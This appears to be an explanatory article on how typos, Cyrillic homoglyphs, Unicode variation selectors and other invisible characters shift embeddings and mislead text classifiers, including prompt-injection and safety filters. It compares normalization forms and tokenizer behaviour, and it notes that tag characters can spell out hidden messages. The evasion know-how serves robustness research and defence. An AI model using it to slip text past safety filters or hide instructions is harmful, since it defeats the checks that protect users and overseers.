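# How typos, homoglyphs and Unicode variation selectors mislead embedding-based text classifiers

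## What are embedding-based classifiers and meaning-preserving perturbations?

Text classification assigns a message to a class, such as spam or not spam. In an embedding-based classifier, a neural model first turns the message into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A second component then picks the class from those numbers alone. A meaning-preserving perturbation is a small change to the characters of a message, such as a typo or a look-alike letter, that leaves the meaning clear to a human reader. The change can still alter the embedding and so change the class the classifier picks.

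Embedding-based classifiers mostly work as filters. Social platforms use them to find abusive posts, and some users respond by swapping in visually similar characters. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from Twitter. Mail and phone services use them against spam and phishing, in which the sender impersonates a trusted party to obtain passwords or money. Detectors of machine-written text, such as the one tested in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Prompt-injection filters protect applications built on large language models from text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) distinguishes direct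 injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the application, from indirect injection, in which the instructions are in a web page or file that the model later takes as input.

### From characters to a verdict

As an example, a filter that picks out billing mail receives the message "Please pay the attached invoice by Friday." Billing mail is the target class, standing in for the spam or abuse that a real filter would detect, and all other mail counts as harmless.

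A computer stores the message as a sequence of characters, each with its own numeric code. A tokenizer cuts this sequence into tokens, usually words or parts of words, all of which come from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up one vector for each token in a table. For the rest of the path, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, give the details of a current Google model. Its token vectors have 512 numbers each. They pass through a transformer of 24 layers, a neural network that repeatedly updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so that the vector for "invoice" comes to depend on "pay" before it and "Friday" after it. At the end there is still one vector per token. The model averages them (mean pooling), applies a learned linear projection that turns the 512 numbers into 768, and divides the result by its own length. If h₁ to hₙ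 are the final token vectors and P is the projection, the embedding φ(x) of a text x is

h̄ = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n, φ(x) = P h̄ / ‖P h̄‖.

A model can also pool by taking only the first token's vector, taking only the last token's, or learning how much weight to give each token. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) compared these options with the plain average on a large multilingual benchmark. The average scored slightly higher, with 53.6 points across task types against 52.6 to 53.1 for the others. It is also the most common default, according to *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026).

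The usual measure of how close two embeddings u and v lie is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The dot product u·v multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1 the denominator is 1, so (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Training raises cosine similarity for pairs of related texts and lowers it for unrelated ones, so the embedding of "Please pay the attached invoice" should be close to that of "The bill is due this week". Cosine similarity is computed from the embeddings, not the spelling, so two texts that look almost the same on screen score high only if the model has learned to give them similar embeddings.

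The second stage is simplest when it is linear. The classifier multiplies each number of the embedding by a learned weight, adds the products and adds a constant:

s = w·φ(x) + b.

Because φ(x) has length 1, w·φ(x) equals ‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the weight vector. The score s therefore depends on the message only through this angle. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, converts s to a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and the filter flags the message if p reaches a threshold τ.

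*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this type for prompts to language models. The filter converts each prompt into an embedding of 384 numbers, can use any of seven classifiers, including logistic regression, and by default flags a prompt when its probability reaches τ = 0.25. That threshold corresponds to a score of ln(0.25/0.75), or about −1.10. If the invoice message had a score of 0.4, its probability would be 0.60 and the filter would flag it. The paper reports that the system catches 95.9% of harmful prompts and takes 37.6 milliseconds per request, which helps explain the design's appeal.

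Lowering the threshold catches more of the target class but also flags more harmless texts. Operators who need to avoid blocking much ordinary traffic often set a fixed false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, and accept the resulting recall, the share of target texts caught. Recall at the same false-positive rate can vary widely between models. At a rate of 1%, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) measured a recall of 44.8% for a small encoder and 10.1% for a guard model that generates its reasoning before the verdict.

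A threshold also fits only the model it was chosen for. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined small classifiers that kept their old threshold when the underlying model changed. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the classifiers' ability to rank harmful texts above harmless ones barely changed. Perturbing text can similarly reduce recall by lowering all the scores while the threshold stays fixed, even if the ranking is still good.

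The second stage can be linear or nonlinear. *MMTEB* (2025), a standard benchmark for embedding models, trains a logistic regression on 8 to 16 labelled examples per class, while Ayub and Majumdar obtained their best results with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Developers can also fine-tune the whole transformer by training it further with a classification layer on top, so that the embedding adapts to the task. In all these designs, the text affects the classifier's output only through its vector.

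### Classifiers that count words or characters

An older design uses no neural model and instead splits the text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive items, and counts them. Each n-gram from the training texts has its own position in a long vector, and most of the vector's entries are zero for any one message.

Raw counts would give too much influence to words that occur everywhere, so most systems weight them by TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form the weight of a term t in a text x is

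tf(t, x) × ln(N / df(t)),

where tf is the number of times the term occurs in the text, N is the number of training texts and df is the number of those texts that contain the term. Suppose that "invoice" occurs in 100 of 10,000 messages and "the" in 9,000. The second factor is then 4.6 for "invoice" and 0.1 for "the". Implementations vary in the details. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), a study of court opinions, replaces the count with log(1 + tf) so that opinions of more than 350,000 characters do not swamp the short ones. A linear classifier then multiplies each weighted count by a learned weight and adds everything up. The formula is the same s = w·φ(x) + b as before, with a vector of counts where the embedding stood.

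The items can be words or characters, and the choice changes what a typo does.

| Features | Runs taken from "pay the invoice" |
|---|---|
| Single words | pay, the, invoice |
| Word pairs | pay the, the invoice |
| Character 3-grams within words | pay, the, inv, nvo, voi, oic, ice |

A misspelt word that never occurred in training has no position in a word vector, so it contributes nothing to the score. In a character vector, it can still share some runs of characters with the correct spelling. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CGU-ILALab at FoodBench-QA 2026*, use both kinds of vector to estimate nutrients from recipes. They use up to 8,000 single words and word pairs, and add up to 12,000 runs of three to five characters specifically to handle typos and spelling variants. *ILID* (2025), on identifying Indian languages, gives the same reason for using runs of two to six characters.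 Neither work measures the benefit by perturbing its texts and comparing the two kinds of feature.

Published descriptions often leave unclear whether a classifier's n-grams are made of characters or words. The term covers both, since *Oldies but Goldies* (2025) follows the usual definition of n-grams as sequences of characters, words or other tokens. In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026) tested filters for phishing by text message in English and Swahili. They describe one filter as a TF-IDF n-gram classifier on "bag-of-words features", without giving n or the unit. That phrase suggests words, as does their explanation that altered tokens no longer match the learned vocabulary. If so, the filter's near-total failure under heavy character changes is evidence about word features, not evidence against character n-grams.

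### What preserving meaning requires

A robustness test compares a classifier with a human reader. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) considers a model not robust if a change to the text alters the model's answer but not people's. If the change confuses people too, the paper argues, the model can't reasonably be expected to keep its original answer. A valid perturbation must therefore let readers recover the original message and leave the correct class unchanged.

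*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides the possible requirements for a perturbation into four: it preserves the meaning, keeps the grammar intact, limits how much the characters change, and does not make a reader suspect tampering. Misspellings break the grammar requirement. Whether suspicion matters depends on the setting. A phishing message has to look genuine, but readers of an abusive post may notice the odd letters and still understand it. Seth and colleagues therefore treat legibility as the deciding requirement.

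The easiest check is to limit the number of edits. The common measure, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It is 1 between "invoice" and "invoce", and 2 between "invoice" and "invocie", which swaps two letters. Seth and colleagues point out that earlier studies allowed one or two changed characters and assumed that the result was readable. They collected about 30,000 judgements from people who saw pairs of altered words. A model given only the number of changed letters and how far the replacements were from the originals agreed with the researchers' own legibility ratings just 56.7% of the time. An edit count is evidently a rough guide, though the annotators saw each word without a sentence around it, and altered words may well be easier to read in running text.

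Asking people is better, if the question is right. Morris and colleagues recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and requiring an average of at least 4. Two published attacks that replaced words with supposed synonyms scored 3.28 and 2.70. When the team tightened the constraints on one of them, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. These figures do not apply to character edits, because a bad synonym can change the meaning in a way that a typo usually does not. But the success rate of character edits also depends heavily on how strictly the study checked its texts. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that visual changes to letters affected people mildly or not at all. Chiuseni and colleagues had a language model generate their altered messages and inspected a sample by hand, which is a lighter check than a reader study.

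Automatic judges scale further but have their own problems. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a catalogue of 68 perturbations from IBM Research and checks them with a language model, which compares 313 pairs of texts for meaning, and separately with edit distance. Formatting changes scored a perfect 1.00, and word-level noise, which includes typos, scored 0.74. Character changes, including homoglyphs (characters that look like others but have different codes), scored low, even though Tran expects a reader to recover the same meaning. A language-model judge also works from tokens, so a strange character may mislead it in much the same way as the classifier under test. Its low rating is therefore weak evidence that the changes would confuse people.

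Tran decided against embedding similarity as the second check because it largely follows the judge's ratings and adds little information. A more basic objection for studies of embedding-based classifiers is that a minimum cosine similarity would discard the edits that move the embedding furthest, which are the ones these studies need to examine.

A change is most certain to preserve meaning when the altered text looks exactly like the original on screen, because no reader can tell them apart. Work with invisible and near-identical characters has produced such pairs, although Morris and colleagues had earlier written that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Seth and colleagues cite this work as the exception among text attacks. This certainty applies only to the fonts and programs in which someone has compared the two texts.

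### Accidental noise, deliberate edits and the attacker's knowledge

Spelling errors and deliberate evasion can produce the same string but call for different tests. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) separates unintentional misspellings from intentional ones, and notes that intentional misspellings are not always evasive, since people also stretch "wow" to ten letters for emphasis. It also distinguishes natural misspellings, found in real writing, from synthetic ones, generated by a program. In the question-answering experiments it reviews, synthetic errors did somewhat more damage on average than natural ones, so a test with generated typos may overstate the harm from ordinary typos. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) raises a related concern that researchers derive generated attacks from known model weaknesses, and these attacks may differ from what people write online.

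Character edits become an attack when someone chooses them to make the classifier err. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) randomly corrupted about 10% of the characters in 30% of its training samples, and classed this as data augmentation because no procedure chose the edits to increase the model's error. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an evasion attack as one that alters an input to an already trained system so that its classification changes. An evasion attack on a text filter succeeds when a perturbed text of the target class passes as harmless.

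NIST sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker has part of this knowledge. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit texts and observe the results, which may be scores or only verdicts. Scores are considerably more useful to an attacker because they show whether an edit had any effect even when the verdict stays the same. Someone posting on a platform usually sees only the verdict, because the post either appears or does not. NIST recommends white-box tests for assessing the worst case.

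The study of phishing texts by Chiuseni and colleagues shows how much this choice can affect a result. Generic edits, made without access to the model, reduced the performance of its two transformers by less than 3%. When the researchers used the models' attention weights to estimate which tokens mattered most and altered up to ten of them, the losses rose to as much as 35%. The word-counting classifiers in the same study were tested only on the generic edits, so comparing the two kinds of classifier also means comparing attackers with different access to the model.

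### Measures of damage

Three quantities describe a filter's performance on clean text. Recall is the number of target texts caught divided by the number of target texts. Precision is the number of target texts caught divided by everything the filter flagged. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only when both are high. Suppose the billing filter receives 100 billing messages and a larger number of harmless ones, and a tester then perturbs only the billing messages.

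| | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing messages caught, of 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Recall under perturbation is 0.72, a loss of 18 points. If the 72 messages were all among the 90 caught before, the attack success rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%. Relative loss of F1, which Chiuseni and colleagues call the Robustness Degradation Ratio, is

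(F1 clean − F1 perturbed) / F1 clean,

and comes to 12%. All three figures describe the same event, and a reader who compares a 20% from one study with a 12% from another may see a difference where there is none.

Papers also define the attack success rate differently. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) uses it for the share of originally correct predictions that become wrong, and reports a rate of 25.41% and a 0.095 drop in F1. Morris and colleagues use it for the share of texts for which an attack finds at least one version that succeeds. Under the second definition, an attack that is allowed to try hundreds of versions of each text will score higher than a single random edit against the same classifier.

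Averages can also hide changes in individual predictions. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, therefore reports a flip rate, the share of predictions that differ from those on the clean text, in either direction. In an example from Tran, replacing words with easily confused ones left the accuracy of several language models almost unchanged, although about fifty of each model's answers changed.

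Chiuseni and colleagues prefer the relative loss because two classifiers can end at the same F1 after losing different shares of their original score. A drop from 0.90 to 0.50 is a 44% loss, while a drop from 0.60 to 0.50 is a 17% loss. But F1 depends on precision, which varies with how common the target class is in the test set. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this dependence.

The robustness gap between two classifiers is the difference in how much performance they lose under the same perturbations. A small gap is credible only if the test set is large. Chiuseni and colleagues tested on about 71 malicious messages, so misclassifying one more message lowers recall by 1.4 percentage points.

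## How do typos, homoglyphs and variation selectors change a text?

Typos, homoglyphs and variation selectors all change the numeric codes in which a computer stores a text. Typos also change what the reader sees, but homoglyphs and variation selectors usually don't, because Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, defines characters separately from the shapes used to display them.

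### Code points, bytes and glyphs

Unicode gives each character a number, its code point. The usual notation is U+ followed by the number in hexadecimal (base 16, written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F). The Latin letter "o" is U+006F, and the Cyrillic letter "о" is U+043E.

To save or send a text, software converts its code points into bytes. UTF-8, the most common encoding on the web, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three or four for a variation selector. UTF-16, which JavaScript uses internally, works in two-byte units. *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard, explains that UTF-16 needs two units for every code point from U+10000 upwards. Python and JavaScript can report different lengths for the same text because Python counts code points and JavaScript counts units.

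A glyph is the shape a font draws on screen. Characters and glyphs don't match one to one. The Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences* FAQ gives the example of "a", which some fonts draw with a hook at the top and others without. A font can also draw "f" and "i" as one joined shape, and many fonts use the same shape for Latin "o" and Cyrillic "о". A text classifier receives only the code points or bytes, not the glyphs that a person reads.

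The table shows the word "invoice" unedited and after each of three edits. The typo drops the second "i", the homoglyph edit replaces the "o" with a Cyrillic "о", and the last edit inserts the variation selector U+FE0F after the "o".

| Form | On screen | Code points (U+) | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | invoice | 0069 006E 0076 006F 0069 0063 0065 | 7 | 7 |
| Typo | invoce | 0069 006E 0076 006F 0063 0065 | 6 | 6 |
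| Homoglyph | invоice | 0069 006E 0076 043E 0069 0063 0065 | 7 | 8 |
| Variation selector | invoice | 0069 006E 0076 006F FE0F 0069 0063 0065 | 8 | 10 |

All three altered words are at a Levenshtein distance of 1 from the clean word, but only the typo is visible. The homoglyph doesn't change the number of characters, so a program that checks only word length wouldn't detect it.

### Typos

Most typos fall into a few simple types.

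| Type | Example | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | invpice | 1 |
| Deletion | invoce | 1 |
| Insertion | invoiice | 1 |
| Swap of two neighbouring letters | invocie | 2 |
| Split word | in voice | 1 |
| Joined words | theinvoice | 1 |

Researchers categorize typos differently. Sperduti and Moreo describe one scheme with three categories (swaps, replaced letters and scrambled words) and another with fourteen. Two studies that report robustness to typos may therefore have tested quite different edits.

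Splitting and joining words changes only the spaces. Splitting "invoice" gives "in voice", which is two correct English words, so a spelling checker that looks up one word at a time doesn't flag them. Other edits can turn one real word into another, as when swapping two letters turns "form" into "from". If this changes the sentence's meaning, the edit is no longer a meaning-preserving perturbation.

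People read misspelt text well. The best-known example is the scrambled word, which keeps its first and last letters in place but rearranges the others, as in "alusobte" for "absolute". Sperduti and Moreo cite psycholinguistic studies from the 1970s onwards to support the claim that people read such text with high accuracy and little loss of performance. They also accept that misspellings make reading harder.

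The result for scrambled words doesn't necessarily apply to all typos. Scrambling keeps the first and last letters of each word, so it can't alter words of three letters or fewer, whereas a random edit may change the first or last letter. In "Please pay the attached invoice by Friday", scrambling would leave "pay", "the" and "by" unchanged, and they would help the reader work out the rest. The reader gets less help when every word has a random error, even if each error is only one edit.

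### Homoglyphs

The simplest homoglyphs can be typed on an ordinary keyboard. Sperduti and Moreo give the example "cl0sed", with a zero in place of the "o". Other alphabets have characters that match much more closely.

The main reference for homoglyphs is the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39. The consortium wrote it mainly to protect names, such as web addresses and user names, from imitation. Its data file, confusables.txt, assigns each listed character a prototype, which is the character or characters that replace it when software compares two strings. For example, the prototype of Cyrillic "с" (U+0441) is Latin "c" (U+0063), and the prototype of "œ" is the two letters "oe". The file lists about 6,565 characters, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* by the software developer paultendo.

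Some confusable characters can be told apart. The Unicode Consortium removed a candidate pair only if the two characters always looked different at common sizes, so a pair that looks alike in some fonts could stay. It also made the relation transitive, so if X is confusable with Y and Y with Z, then X counts as confusable with Z even if X and Z look different. The dotless "ı" counts as confusable with "i" because the two look the same when each has an accent.

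A second, stricter file, intentional.txt, lists characters that a designer would probably draw identically within one typeface. A table of look-alikes on the website of IANA, which coordinates internet names and numbers, lists Greek U+03BF, Cyrillic U+043E and Armenian U+0585 as identical to Latin "o".

*Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2020) used this stricter file to replace 25% of the characters in passages for a question-answering test. In a sample of 100 passages, people could not tell the altered text from the original. Machine paraphrasing of sentences preserved the meaning in 83% of cases, and replacing a quarter of the words with related ones preserved it in 65%. A test that draws its homoglyphs from confusables.txt instead would include pairs that many readers can tell apart, and would need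 its own check with readers.

How alike two letters look also depends on the font. paultendo measured the distance between the shapes of 14 lowercase Latin letters and their Cyrillic counterparts across dozens of fonts. The 14 include every letter in "invoice" except "v".

| Latin letter | Cyrillic counterpart | Fonts in which the measured distance was zero |
|---|---|---|
| i | і (U+0456) | 50 of 62 |
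| c | с (U+0441) | 45 of 61 |
| o | о (U+043E) | 44 of 61 |
| e | е (U+0435) | 44 of 61 |
| n | п (U+043F) | 3 of 60 |

The Cyrillic "п" is in the confusables data, but most people would notice it in the middle of an English word. The other four letters fill five of the seven positions in "invoice". Each of these positions can hold the Latin or the Cyrillic letter, which gives 2⁵ = 32 spellings. One is the clean word, and the other 31 look like it in any font that draws all four pairs identically. A list of forbidden spellings would need 31 extra entries to cover these Cyrillic substitutions in this one word.

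Software can check whether a word mixes alphabets. The Unicode Consortium calls a string mixed-script if no single script covers all its characters. Examples are "paypal" with two Cyrillic letters and "invoice" with a Cyrillic "о". The check misses "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, because that string is single-script. It also misses "Circ1e" with a digit and words in mathematical sans-serif letters, because digits and Unicode's special letters for mathematics belong to no particular script.

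### Variation selectors

A variation selector specifies a particular form of the character before it. The font determines most differences in a character's shape, but in a few cases the writer of a plain text needs to choose the form. The base character and the selector together form a variation sequence.

Variation selectors occupy two main ranges and number 256 in all. The range U+FE00 to U+FE0F has 16, and U+E0100 to U+E01EF, in the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Selectors Supplement*, has 240.

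Variation selectors are most familiar from emoji. U+FE0F after the heart ♥ (U+2665) specifies the coloured emoji, and U+FE0E specifies the plain text symbol. UnicodeFYI's *Variation Selector*, a reference page for programmers, shows that the heart has a length of 1 in code without a selector and 2 with one, and that the two strings don't count as equal. Selectors in the same first range are also used in mathematics, where U+FE00 after the union sign specifies a version with serifs.

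East Asian text mainly uses the second range. The Japanese character 辺, for example, has several registered forms, and U+E0100 and U+E0101 select two of them. The choice can matter in personal names and legal documents, where people expect one exact form. Mongolian letters change shape with their position in the word, in ways that software can't always predict, so the script has its own selectors outside the two main ranges, U+180B to U+180D and U+180F.

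Only sequences that Unicode has listed or registered are valid. For any other pair, the Unicode Consortium says software should display the base character as usual and show nothing for the selector. No list includes "o" followed by U+FE0F, so the altered "invoice" in the first table looks unaltered. Unicode does list the digits 0 to 9 with the emoji selector, because they form the base of keycap emoji, and some programs draw a digit differently when the selector follows it.

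The consortium advises programs that don't support variation sequences to ignore the selector, normally in searching and sorting as well as in display. A program that follows this advice would find the altered "invoice" in a search for the clean word. Tokenizers for language models often pass the selector on as extra input, so the model receives something that a reader wouldn't notice and such a search would ignore.

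A document submitted to the Unicode Consortium in 2026 pointed out that the Unicode Standard defined a variation sequence as two characters but had no clear rule for several selectors in a row, or for a selector without a base character. The Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* announced revised wording on variation sequences and conformance. Existing programs may still handle long runs of selectors differently.

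### Other invisible characters

Several other characters normally show nothing, although they have different purposes and become visible in different circumstances.

| Character | Purpose | Where it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Marks a possible line break in scripts without spaces, such as Thai | At the end of a line, or where software spaces letters out |
| Zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) | Keeps neighbouring letters from joining | In Arabic script, or where a font would have joined "f" and "i" |
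| Zero-width joiner (U+200D) | Asks for a closer connection between characters | In Arabic and Indic scripts and in combined emoji |
| Soft hyphen (U+00AD) | Marks a place to hyphenate a word | As a hyphen at the end of a line |
| Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) | Originally labelled the language of a text; now used in a few flag emoji | After a black flag emoji |

A zero-width space inside "invoice" is invisible in the middle of a line, but it lets the word break across lines there without a hyphen. The Unicode Consortium warns that "zero width" is not always literal, because a program that stretches a line to fill the column may add space at that point. A soft hyphen is also invisible unless the line breaks at it.

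Some languages need zero-width joiners and non-joiners for correct spelling. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. Without the zero-width joiner, the first cluster of letters in the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka has an unacceptable shape.

Unlike the rest, most tag characters correspond to an ordinary keyboard character, so a row of them can spell out a hidden message. A zero-width space carries no text and only interrupts the word around it. A classifier that receives tag characters may therefore have to handle extra content as well as disrupted spelling.

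Whether a character is invisible depends on the program, the font and the characters around it. An editor set to display hidden characters will reveal all of them. A browser that lacks the right font may take the base letter and the selector from different fonts. The Unicode Consortium advises browser developers to treat the two as one unit to prevent this.

Invisible characters also tend to survive the processing that text goes through before it reaches a model. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) used 121 of them to mark documents, so that an author could later find out whether someone had trained a language model on the text. They inserted the characters in groups of four between words and left the visible text unchanged. The marks survived publication on four websites, including Wikipedia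 and GitHub, and six standard pipelines for cleaning training data. Ten tokenizers recognised them reliably. Ordinary text processing therefore can't be relied on to remove such characters, though a spam filter may treat them differently, since these pipelines prepare training data and don't screen messages.

### What each normal form undoes

Unicode often allows more than one way to write the same text. The letter "é" can be the single character U+00E9, or an "e" followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The two look the same, but a program that compares code points treats them as different. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines standard forms that remove such differences.

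NFD, or Normalization Form D, splits characters such as "é" into a letter and its accent, and puts multiple accents in a fixed order. NFC does the same and then rejoins the parts wherever a combined character exists. Both deal with canonically equivalent sequences, which represent the same abstract character and should always look the same.

NFKC (the K stands for compatibility) also replaces variants of the same abstract character, which may look different, with a standard form. It turns a full-width "ｏ" into an ordinary "o", the ligature "ﬁ" into two letters, and a superscript 2 into a plain 2. These replacements can change a text's meaning, as when "10²" becomes "102", so the consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

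NFC and NFKC leave a Cyrillic "о" unchanged because Unicode treats it and the Latin "o" as different abstract characters that look alike, and doesn't define them as equivalent under either form. Both forms also keep variation selectors, because neither has a replacement for them. No normal form changes text made up entirely of basic English letters, digits and punctuation, so normalization can't correct an ordinary typo.

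NFKC_Casefold is meant for case-insensitive comparison of identifiers. It makes the same replacements as NFKC, removes case differences, and deletes every character that Unicode classes as default-ignorable. Software that doesn't support a character of this class should normally show nothing for it. The class includes the variation selectors, the zero-width characters in the table above, the soft hyphen and the tag characters. Python's standard library offers NFKC and lowercasing but not NFKC_Casefold, and combining those two steps leaves the variation selectors in the text.

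The skeleton from Unicode Technical Standard 39 is the only one of these operations that deals with look-alikes from other alphabets. For text without right-to-left letters, software computes it in four steps:

1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Delete all default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype from confusables.txt.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. Suppose "invoice" contains a Cyrillic "о" followed by U+FE0F. The second step deletes the selector, the third replaces the Cyrillic letter with a Latin "o", and the first and fourth change nothing. The result is "invoice", which is also the skeleton of the clean word.

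In the next table, "yes" means that the altered word and the clean one become identical after the operation.

| Change to "invoice" | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing letter (invoce) | no | no | no | no |
| Digit for a letter (invo1ce) | no | no | no | no |
| Added accent (invóice) | no | no | no | no |
| Full-width letter (invｏice) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyrillic "о" | no | no | no | yes |
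| Variation selector after "o" | no | no | yes | yes |
| Zero-width space | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tag character | no | no | yes | yes |

The skeleton fails on "invo1ce" because the prototype of the digit 1 is a small "l", so the result is "involce". It also damages clean text. The prototype of "m" is "rn", so "payment 11" becomes "payrnent ll". For this reason, the Unicode Consortium says that skeletons are only for testing whether two strings are confusable, not for normalising identifiers. If messages were converted to skeletons, a classifier trained on ordinary English would receive unfamiliar spellings even from unaltered messages.

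NFKC and the confusables data also disagree about some characters, 31 by paultendo's count. One is the long s, "ſ", an old form of "s", which NFKC turns into "s" and the confusables data into "f". If someone writes "invoices" with a long s at the end, NFKC restores the word, but the skeleton is "invoicef". According to paultendo, this happens because the skeleton starts from NFD, which leaves the long s unchanged, so the character is still there when the third step looks up its prototype. Applying NFKC before computing the skeleton avoids the error.

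Typos need a different kind of correction that draws on knowledge of words. Even then, a word may not have a single correct form to restore. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of "labor" and "labour", both standard spellings that a language system should handle equally well.

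## How does one changed character move an embedding?

An embedding model receives token numbers, not letters. A familiar word usually has its own number in the tokenizer's vocabulary, but changing one character means the word no longer matches that entry. The tokenizer then represents the word with other entries, which changes the input to every later stage of the model and therefore the embedding.

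### How a tokenizer cuts an altered word

Most tokenizers choose their vocabulary by counting how often strings occur in a large collection of text. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common method, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up with their own entries, while rare words and most typos have entries only for their parts. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen tokenizers with vocabularies of 259 to about 256,000 entries, and notes that a tokenizer built from web text is more likely to have an entry for the typo "teh" than one built from carefully edited text.

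BERT, a 2018 Google transformer on which many embedding models build, uses a related method called WordPiece. Later models including DistilBERT and MPNet reuse it, according to *WordPiece tokenization*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models. In the Python code that Hugging Face (2018) distributes for BERT, the tokenizer finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then repeats the search from where that entry ended until it reaches the end of the word. Pieces that continue a word are marked "##", so "unaffable" becomes "un", "##aff" and "##able". If nothing matches at some point, the tokenizer discards the pieces it has found and replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token.

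Other tokenizers fall back to bytes, representing any character missing from the vocabulary by its UTF-8 bytes. The next table applies both rules to "invoice" with a small invented vocabulary: "invoice", "in", "vo", "v", "ice" and "ce".

| Form | With an unknown token | With byte fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | invoice | invoice |
| Typo (invoce) | in, ##vo, ##ce | in, vo, ce |
| Cyrillic "о" | unknown | in, v, D0, BE, ice |
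| Variation selector after "o" | unknown | in, vo, EF, B8, 8F, ice |

An unknown token removes the word's identity, because every word without a match gets the same token, and the model can only guess the word from its context. Byte fallback keeps all the information but spreads it over more tokens, some of which may have been rare in the English text the model was trained on.

Altıntaş and colleagues publish real splits for "doctor" and the typo "doctro", which swaps the last two letters.

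| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT (multilingual BERT) | doctor | doc, ##tro |
| GPT-2 | doctor | doct, ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

In the first five rows, the misspelt word shares no token with the correct one. ByT5, which uses bytes as its tokens, keeps the first four of its six. The Levenshtein distance between the two spellings, counted in tokens, is two for both mBERT and ByT5, but for mBERT those two edits replace all of the word's tokens.

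The new pieces can also have meanings of their own. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one extra letter turns "young" into "youneg", which a tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". The first piece is a common English word unrelated to age.

A spelling error doesn't always make the tokenizer's split worse. The Turkish word "saatteki" ("in the hour") contains "saat", the word for hour. Altıntaş and colleagues found that two tokenizers split the correct spelling into "sa", "atte" and "ki", which breaks up that root. The same tokenizers split the misspelling "saatdeki" into "saat", "de" and "ki", which keeps the root whole. For another Turkish word, mBERT's tokenizer turned the correct spelling into the unknown token but split the misspelling into two pieces.

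### Characters that the tokenizer deletes first

Many tokenizers clean text before splitting it into tokens, which removes some edits before the vocabulary lookup. Whether they delete a character depends on its Unicode category. Zero-width spaces, joiners and non-joiners, soft hyphens and tag characters are format characters. Variation selectors are nonspacing marks, like combining accents.

By default, every Hugging Face BERT tokenizer deletes control and format characters, except tabs and line breaks, which it turns into ordinary spaces. Only the "uncased" versions, which convert text to lowercase, also split accented letters into a letter and a mark with NFD and delete all nonspacing marks by default. The faster version of the code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2* follows the same rules, and it links the deletion of marks to lowercasing unless a developer sets the two separately.

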